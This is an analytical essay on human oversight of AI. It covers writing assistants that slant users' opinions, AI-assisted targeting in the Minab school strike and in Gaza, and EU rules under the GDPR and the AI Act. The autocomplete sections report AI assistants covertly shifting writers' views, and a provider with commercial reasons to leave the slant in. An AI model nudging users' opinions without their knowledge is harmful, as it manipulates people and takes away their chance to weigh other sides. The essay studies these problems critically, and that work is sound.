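In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a replay of themselves writing with a one-sided assistant and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures don't independently confirm its findings, but they help explain them.

The timing of suggestions matters a great deal. A suggestion appears within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer has finished her thought. She then starts to consider whether she agrees with it instead of working out what she thinks. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

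Writers who saw a suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. Some of this association must be reverse causation, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, and someone already writing about bullying will get more suggestions about bullying. But writers randomly assigned different assistants also wrote about different topics, which reverse causation can't explain.

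The assistant may also persuade writers by suggesting reasons they hadn't considered, as a good adviser would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people who read the reasons as a list changed their opinions less. In the 2023 experiment, the slant was also present from the first sentence, before the assistant could have offered many arguments.

The suggested text also acts as a default. It is already on the screen in grey, and accepting it takes one key, while disagreeing means writing a sentence. Two participants said that after several good suggestions they began pressing the key without reading to the end, which is automation bias on a small scale. A default can explain why one-sided sentences end up in the text, but not why opinions also shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

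Writing down a view can strengthen it. People may work out what they believe from what they have just written, adjust their opinion to match it, or find that the arguments they used come to mind more easily afterwards. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, felt that it needed an explanation, and added one from personal experience, which made the argument partly their own. This would explain why autocomplete had more effect than a list, but Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

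### What makes influence objectionable

The objection to a slanted writing assistant must be about how or why its designer influences people, not about influence alone. Teachers influence opinions by choosing which examples to use, advisers by recommending one pension over another, and editors by deciding what goes on the front page, but people are still responsible for the opinions they form as a result.

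Writers' ignorance of the assistant's bias may explain some of its influence, but probably not all of it. Readers usually know which way a newspaper leans and can allow for it, whereas most writers in the experiments thought their assistant was balanced. Yet warning them did not solve the problem. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of autocomplete experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the researchers told people before and after, "and nothing helped".

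Hiding an assistant's bias from its users can be wrong even if disclosing it wouldn't reduce its effect on their opinions. A writer who doesn't know that a company has told her assistant to favour fracking can't choose to switch it off for that reason. She is in the same position as the planner who didn't know that the software had dropped the drivers' lunch break.

Influence is more dangerous at scale, though not more wrong towards any one person. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election. If an assistant changed the minds of 10% of its users, as in the 2023 survey, 200,000 users would be enough. The 10% rate is a generous assumption, because a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion about social media, and the experiments measured opinions soon after the writing.

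A more certain effect of widespread use is that writers seem more alike. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of AI-assisted writers varied less on 22 of 29 measures. A biased teacher affects one classroom, and the teacher next door may have the opposite bias, but millions of people can use the same model with the same bias.

The effect appeared even though the researchers had nothing to gain from anyone's opinion of fracking. A designer's interests matter more after someone discovers a slant. Röttger and colleagues built a version that generated several paragraphs and chose the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to like its product therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in, even if nobody there cares about politics.

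The lack of rival sources seems at least as serious as concealment. Someone who reads a slanted newspaper can hear the other side from a colleague, but autocomplete offers one continuation while the writer is deciding what to say. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries that such systems can shape what people see so thoroughly that they can't tell when their sources are wrong. An AI also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that might make someone doubt a human expert.

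Influence is therefore worst when it is hidden and has no competition, because the writer has no reason to look for the other side and no easy way to come across it. Schools can also influence children this way, since a ten-year-old won't know which chapters the textbook left out. But parents, inspectors and other teachers can read the textbook, while an assistant's suggestions disappear as soon as the writer types something else.

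### What might help

Disclosure has worked poorly so far. The warnings for autocomplete failed, and Röttger and colleagues had little more success with a pop-up telling writers, for example, that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme. It had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Disclosure is still worth having because it lets people and employers choose another product and lets outsiders complain, but it shouldn't count as protection for someone who keeps using the assistant.

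Making people stop and think works a little better. In a randomised experiment, *Think Before You Accept* (2026) found that students who had to justify accepting an AI's revisions got better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, though some wrote superficial justifications. But a one-sided suggestion need not be flawed. The participant who accepted the points about fake news and harassment could have justified each of them, and checking individual sentences would not have revealed that the case for social media was missing.

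Using several assistants could supply the missing side if they differ. One of Lange's conditions for relying on an AI is that no comparably reliable source disagrees with it. A second assistant would expose a company that had secretly told the first to favour fracking, but it would help less with slants that the whole industry shares. Röttger and colleagues never found any two of their three models significantly distorting a writer's image in opposite directions. A user who consulted all three might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

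User-set defaults look more promising. Bhat and colleagues suggest showing inline completions only when the writer's direction is clear, and putting in a sidebar any suggestions that could change the topic or argument. A writer could also keep the assistant off until she has a draft. Naaman turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

There is some evidence that writing a draft before using AI reduces how much the AI distorts readers' impressions. In the British study, the AI changed those impressions by about 10 points on average when it had only the writer's rating or bullet points, but by 5 or 6 when it revised a full paragraph.

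People who answer a question before seeing an AI's answer may still change their minds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Doctors did no better when they classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's advice. Writing a draft before using an assistant does at least give the writer something to compare with the final version.

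### Who answers for the opinion

Suppose a school governor uses autocomplete to draft a recommendation on standardized testing. The assistant repeatedly suggests arguments for testing. She accepts a few, adds examples from her own school, and recommends keeping the tests.

She made the decision, understood what she wrote, and could have written the opposite, so she seems to meet both premises of the accountability argument. But she might have recommended the opposite with a different assistant. This is close to the "attributability gap", because the decision may not be fully her own.

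The governor should still answer for recommending the tests, because she can explain her reasons, hear objections and change her mind. It doesn't matter here that some of her reasons came from software, since everyone's opinions come partly from outside sources. If the draft contains a false statistic, she is to blame for not checking it. A governor ought to look for the case against the tests before recommending them, with or without a writing assistant.

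It would be unfair to blame her for not noticing the slant, since most people in the experiments didn't notice it and warnings didn't protect them. The provider is responsible for the slant. If the company secretly instructed the assistant to favour testing, it misled her, and it can't excuse itself by pointing out that she pressed the key. Workday's argument that employers make the hiring decisions has the same weakness. If the slant arose by accident in training, the company is less to blame at first, but once somebody has shown that the slant exists, the company is responsible for leaving it in place.

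The provider's share of the responsibility doesn't reduce hers, just as Uber's decision to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking didn't excuse Vasquez for not watching the road. The school authority may also be responsible if it chose the assistant and left the suggestions on by default for everyone.

The governor can't detect the slant from her own draft, just as a recruiter can't detect a biased system from one shortlist. To detect it, somebody has to compare many texts written with and without the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had tools for catching offensive text but nothing comparable for monitoring a model's opinions. Röttger's experiment shows one way to monitor those opinions, and a provider could run the same comparison before releasing a new model.

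## AI-assisted military targeting: Minab and the speed of human review

A missile strike cannot be undone, so the demand for a human decision is especially strong in war. Much of the philosophical case for requiring one goes back to Robert Sparrow's paper *Killer Robots* (2007), which argued that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Sparrow imagines an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The AI has reasons for doing so, such as the resources needed to guard prisoners. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but it's unclear whom to charge when there is no pilot.

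The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the military accepted the risk. The programmers also can't predict everything that a learning system will do. The officer who sent the aircraft out is a better candidate for blame, since officers already answer for shells that land off target. But the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less the officer's order determines who dies. Sparrow rules out blaming the machine because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control but who are too young to be held responsible. Since he thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each death, he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

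The argument is weakest on the officer's responsibility. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it might bomb surrendering soldiers can be blamed for gambling with their lives, even without choosing the victims. An obvious way to avoid the problem is to have a person decide on each strike, but Sparrow expected the pace of combat to force that person out of the decision again.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

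American policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Under a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so the captain exercises judgement earlier, by deciding when to switch the defences on.

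Critics object that a military can comply by deciding that very little judgement is appropriate. Many want "meaningful human control" instead, though people disagree about what that means too.

The directive also covers weapons, but much military AI is software that helps people choose targets for ordinary missiles. A person is already in the loop when such software is used, and the dispute is about what that person has to know and do.

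### What Maven does

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes how it works. A targeting decision goes roughly like this:

1. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. The US command for the Middle East, Central Command, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024.
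2. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

People can therefore stop a strike at several points. But fixed targets such as military bases usually come from lists analysts compiled over many years, so the most important human judgement about a building may be a decade old.

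Maven also contains a language model, which until 2026 was Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that the model scans and summarises documents, but Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

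In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but these figures support only the claim about speed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather.

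### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. That day a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during school hours.

The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a wall dividing the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Michigan Public (2026). The school had its own website.

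Evidence from the site points to American Tomahawk cruise missiles. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. As of September, the United States had not formally accepted responsibility.

The number of dead is uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

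The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict. News reports quote two descriptions of the crime: launching an indiscriminate attack, and "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission also concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The operators may have hit the building they aimed at while believing it was still part of the base, which is a simpler explanation than an intent to kill children.

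### What the Pentagon inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The public knows about it only from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and they describe three failures.

The first is outdated intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the database entry.

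Yuan (2026), relaying CNN for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that both of the military's target databases contained a warning that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the most threatening ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and never got to many others. Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

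Staff cuts were another problem. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site, according to a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation (Erfan, 2026). The Pentagon's main centre for protecting civilians went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to a report and two defence officials cited by The Intercept (2026).

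The remaining failure is over-reliance on AI, or automation bias. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among its recommended targets, and that some staff had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven gave no warning, and they apparently took that as reassurance.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If nobody asked for a feature that checks old intelligence, it's hard to blame the software for lacking one. But Palantir's share of the blame also depends on what it told users Maven would catch, which isn't public.

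In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people rather than AI. They argued that a base like this would have been on a target list for years, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. This can be reconciled with the later reports, because people made the original mistake and the software then passed it on to commanders at a speed that left less time to find it. The newsletter's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes well beyond what Bloomberg's sources said.

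The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but he is probably right, because Pentagon officials also say commanders make these decisions and there are no reports that Maven ordered the strike.

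So the first premise of the accountability argument was very likely true in Minab, and children died anyway. As for the second premise, the commanders could have decided otherwise. They didn't know that the building was a school, but if Cohen's sources are right, they had been warned that their information might be too old to use. Unlike the Dutch benefits officials, who had no way to find out why the model had flagged a family, the commanders could have ordered a new look at the site or left it off the first day's list.

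### The time budget

Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. The time spent reviewing each target can't be worked out from that rate, because many people can work at once and much of the work happens beforehand. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

A better measure is the number of person-hours available. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each takes 1,000 person-hours, or 84 people working a 12-hour shift. A team of 20, like the one in the Maven exercises, has 240 person-hours per shift, or about 14 minutes per target if they do nothing else. The 2,000 people in the older cell would have had 24,000 person-hours, or 24 per target. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a military can lose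 review time without anybody deciding to check less. If software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 and the other 1,980 move to other jobs, most of the people who might have noticed the playground are no longer reviewing targets.

The civilian-harm team could not have reviewed all 1,000 targets in a day. At an hour per target and eight hours a day, ten specialists would have needed two and a half working weeks, and one specialist would have needed 25 weeks. The team would have had to start well before the war or choose which targets to review.

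Fourteen minutes could have been enough to catch the mistake at Minab. The school's website and recent satellite images were available, and an ordinary internet search would have raised doubts. But reviewers who only rechecked the official record would have seen the same wrong information, however long they took.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The shortest reported review times come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the investigation, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that around one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong.

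At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. If 100 of them were mistakes, checking only that each target was a man would catch only the women among those 100. The reviewer could reject a target, but this check gave him no way to tell a wrongly identified man from a militant. The review would be nearly useless even if he were fully alert, and it would get worse as his attention faded, as happens to programmers with permission prompts.

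The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently to make sure it is lawful. The two accounts could both be partly true, since officers under pressure may not carry out the independent examination that the rules require. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened without records of how long reviewers spent on each case and what they looked at.

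### Somalia, before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI say that it makes strikes more precise, which should mean fewer civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looks for this effect in Somalia, where the US military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, published *Maven's dawn* in November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side:

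| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths matches the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

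Neither part shows that Maven was the cause. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly removed a rule for parts of Somalia that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Lower-ranking officers also gained the power to approve strikes. Looser rules could explain both the larger number of strikes and the higher toll. But the comparison isn't a clean test of the rules, because about nine months of the "before" period came after the change. Comparing those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be more informative, though the nine months may contain too few strikes to show much.

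The figures do count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians. If Maven did much to protect civilians in Somalia, other changes must have outweighed that effect. Shabibi also notes that finding more targets faster is one of Maven's purposes, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. The Pentagon could help settle this by disclosing which strikes used AI, but it rarely does.

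Shabibi describes one strike in which Maven's role is now known. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection gave no information about who was in the vehicle. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

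### Using AI to check more

The case for more AI in targeting is stronger than Minab makes it look. People had missed the school for years. Albergotti argues that software is less likely to make this kind of mistake because it can compare thousands of old and new satellite images and search public listings. No analyst has time to do that for every building on a list of thousands.

Central Command seems to agree. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, it worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes after the strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

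A check like this could give reviewers enough time. Suppose the software compares 1,000 targets with public maps and finds 50 with a school, clinic or mosque within 100 metres. Ten specialists could review all 50 in a ten-hour day, with one person spending two hours on each. As with the hospital that sends its doctors only the doubtful scans, people would spend the most time where a mistake is most likely.

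But one specialist would need ten such days, so the software can't replace the team. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon was building an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm while cutting staff and scrapping a database of past cases. The Pentagon would then be using AI to check with fewer people rather than to check more.

Two other problems would remain. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a mistake it finds may stay there unless a person fixes it. And if the reports are right, commanders had already bypassed one warning because they were in a hurry. Another warning would help only if someone had the authority to delay a strike until an analyst had dealt with it.

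Targeting can also become more accurate and still kill more people. Suppose a military hits 100 targets a day and one in 100 is a mistake. If AI halves the error rate but lets the military hit 1,000 targets a day, there will be five mistakes a day instead of one. Some of the additional strikes might shorten the war and save lives, but that claim needs its own evidence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran were still fighting in late November. It quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

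### Who has answered for Minab

A few weeks after the strike, Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Central Command, said that for any lethal strike "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". The military has not yet publicly held a commander responsible for this one. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the inquiry was still unpublished, and press reports do not name anyone the Pentagon has disciplined.

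Trump initially suggested that Iran was to blame. The officer leading the inquiry submitted a first report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress, and it remains there. About two dozen senators demanded the findings over the summer. Asked in July whether he would release them, Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. That date has passed, and the report has still not been released.

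The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered such a review by early July. They link this to an earlier agency review that contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director lost his job after the press reported on that earlier review. Another official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace the usual review, and that the failures went back years and took time to examine.

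Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the danger depends most on whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and less on whether a person or a machine decides. He may understate the importance of checks before a strike, but a military that doesn't study its mistakes will probably repeat them.

Minab doesn't fit Sparrow's argument well. In his example, nobody is to blame because the aircraft itself made the choice, whereas here there are several people to examine. Commanders approved the strike, reportedly despite a warning. Officials set the pace and cut the staff who might have objected, and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained databases that were years out of date. Each had some control over the outcome, so there probably isn't an accountability gap in the strict sense. But the public doesn't know who did what, because the institution that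 employed them all also holds the evidence. Even if the report appears, a junior analyst who failed to update one entry could become the moral crumple zone.

### What the United States and China have promised

In November 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement.

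These statements don't legally commit either country to anything. The two sides haven't agreed on a text or defined involvement, and neither has a way to check on the other. The statements may still have some value, since critics can hold a government to its public endorsement of human control, and officials can work out details later. The two countries had already made a narrower promise in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

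A binding treaty might not cover systems like Maven either. Bot Mutiny reports that countries met at the UN in November to decide whether to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the definition used there covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target, whereas Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes.

Bessent's version of the promise would not have protected the school even if both governments had kept it, because people were already involved in that decision. A 20-second approval would also satisfy it. A promise that could have made a difference in Minab would set a maximum age for the intelligence on a target, specify who can stop a strike when the intelligence is older than that, and set a deadline for a government to publish its findings after it hits the wrong building.

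## European law on human oversight

Two European Union laws on human oversight are binding, unlike the American and Chinese statements on human control, but they bind companies and public bodies, not armies in combat. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits which decisions an organisation may leave entirely to a machine. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of certain systems, but not until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

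### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person then has safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

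Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee confirms the refusal. The bank can argue that the employee made the decision, and that Article 22 and its safeguards therefore don't apply. But if she confirms 500 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each. The bank's customers may be worse off than if it openly let software decide, because they could then at least demand that somebody look at their case.

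In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidance saying that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Green (2021) quotes this guidance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Britain's data protection regulator took a similar position in 2020.

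Authority and competence are close to causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set. But an employee can have both and still confirm everything without reading the files, so a regulator would also have to check how long she spends on each case and what she sees.

### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her.

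OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. The company told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, which is essentially Workday's defence in California. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

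The judges checked three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

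The score was itself a decision because lenders drew "strongly" on it. This was true even if a bank employee later approved the refusal, since no person had taken part in producing the score.

The judges worried that if SCHUFA hadn't made a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the judgment, this kind of scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided an exception, and had already expressed serious doubts.

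The same reasoning seems to cover hiring software that passes on only the top 10% of applicants, since no recruiter considers the rest. It fits the Dutch childcare benefits case less well, because a high risk score there led to a review, and the official then had to find grounds for refusing the claim.

It is also unclear how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the rule to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. If banks refused only 70% of people with low scores, SCHUFA could argue that the banks were deciding. A lender could then escape the rule by overruling the score more often, even if its staff had no good reason to.

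### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, while Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to ensure that the people overseeing AI systems can do so effectively. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026, after the latest amendments to the Act.

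**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, including by giving it a suitable interface. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes what can happen without one. In 2017, the US Navy destroyer John McCain hit another ship, and ten sailors died. The crew's new navigation system showed which station was steering in a notice so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the system and install it on its destroyers over the next decade.

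**Paragraph 2** sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

**Paragraph 3** requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

**Paragraph 4** lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

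- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output
- (e) interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

Points (d) and (e) give the overseer causal power, and a provider can supply both with a few buttons, but the other points are harder to meet. The 2021 draft said the overseer should "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits, while the final text requires only a proper understanding. Even that may not be enough to detect anomalies, given how few doctors in the heart-sound experiment reported that their AI had stopped working.

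Point (b) is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. But it requires only that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias, and people who know about a bias often follow it anyway. No point in the list covers what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, such as a recruiter's wish for a fair result.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have verified it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that they must verify it separately, so one person can't simply countersign the other's decision. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

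If each checker wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 9%. In practice their mistakes are probably related, because both see the same blurred photograph of two people who look alike.

### What the deployer must do

Crootof and colleagues criticised the draft of the Act for leaving nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. The provider had to make oversight possible, but the organisation using the system only had to follow the provider's instructions. It didn't have to train the overseer, give her any authority or protect her from fatigue.

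The final Act partly fixes this. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer that put an untrained temp in charge of its hiring software would break this rule, however well the provider had designed the software.

Formal authority may have little effect, though. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that American doctors have to consult before prescribing opioids. The company that makes it insists that its score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, and researchers worry that the program wrongly flags cancer patients. So even a competent doctor with the authority to overrule the score has a strong reason not to.

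*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. Providers have to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer decides how many cases the overseer gets and what happens if she falls behind. A warning on the screen won't help much if she has 20 seconds to read it along with everything else in the case. A requirement to give her enough time would probably do more, but neither the article on providers' duties nor the one on deployers' duties sets a minimum.

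### The new start dates

These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now start on these dates for both providers and deployers:

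| Type of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26(2), but a separate duty to support staff in learning about AI already applies.

The delay gives a standards committee time to work out how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The standard may matter more than the article, because engineers will learn from it what "effectively overseen" means in practice. If it requires only a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, most providers will do only that.

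Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly gives the EU more time and that its changes are largely cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. One can agree that the Omnibus did not address the main problems and still think that the oversight rules demand too little.

### Who pays when oversight fails

The AI Act regulates providers and deployers but doesn't set up a system for compensating people harmed by AI. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output, so that the victim didn't have to prove this link. The Commission announced in February 2025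 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

The directive would have helped less with human oversight than its name suggests, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave information or advice and a person then caused the damage. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act as easily as if no AI were involved. The exclusion would have applied, for instance, to harm caused by a doctor who followed an AI's wrong diagnosis. This reasoning assumes that the human act explains the harm, which is doubtful when the doctor had no way of knowing that the software had begun to fail.

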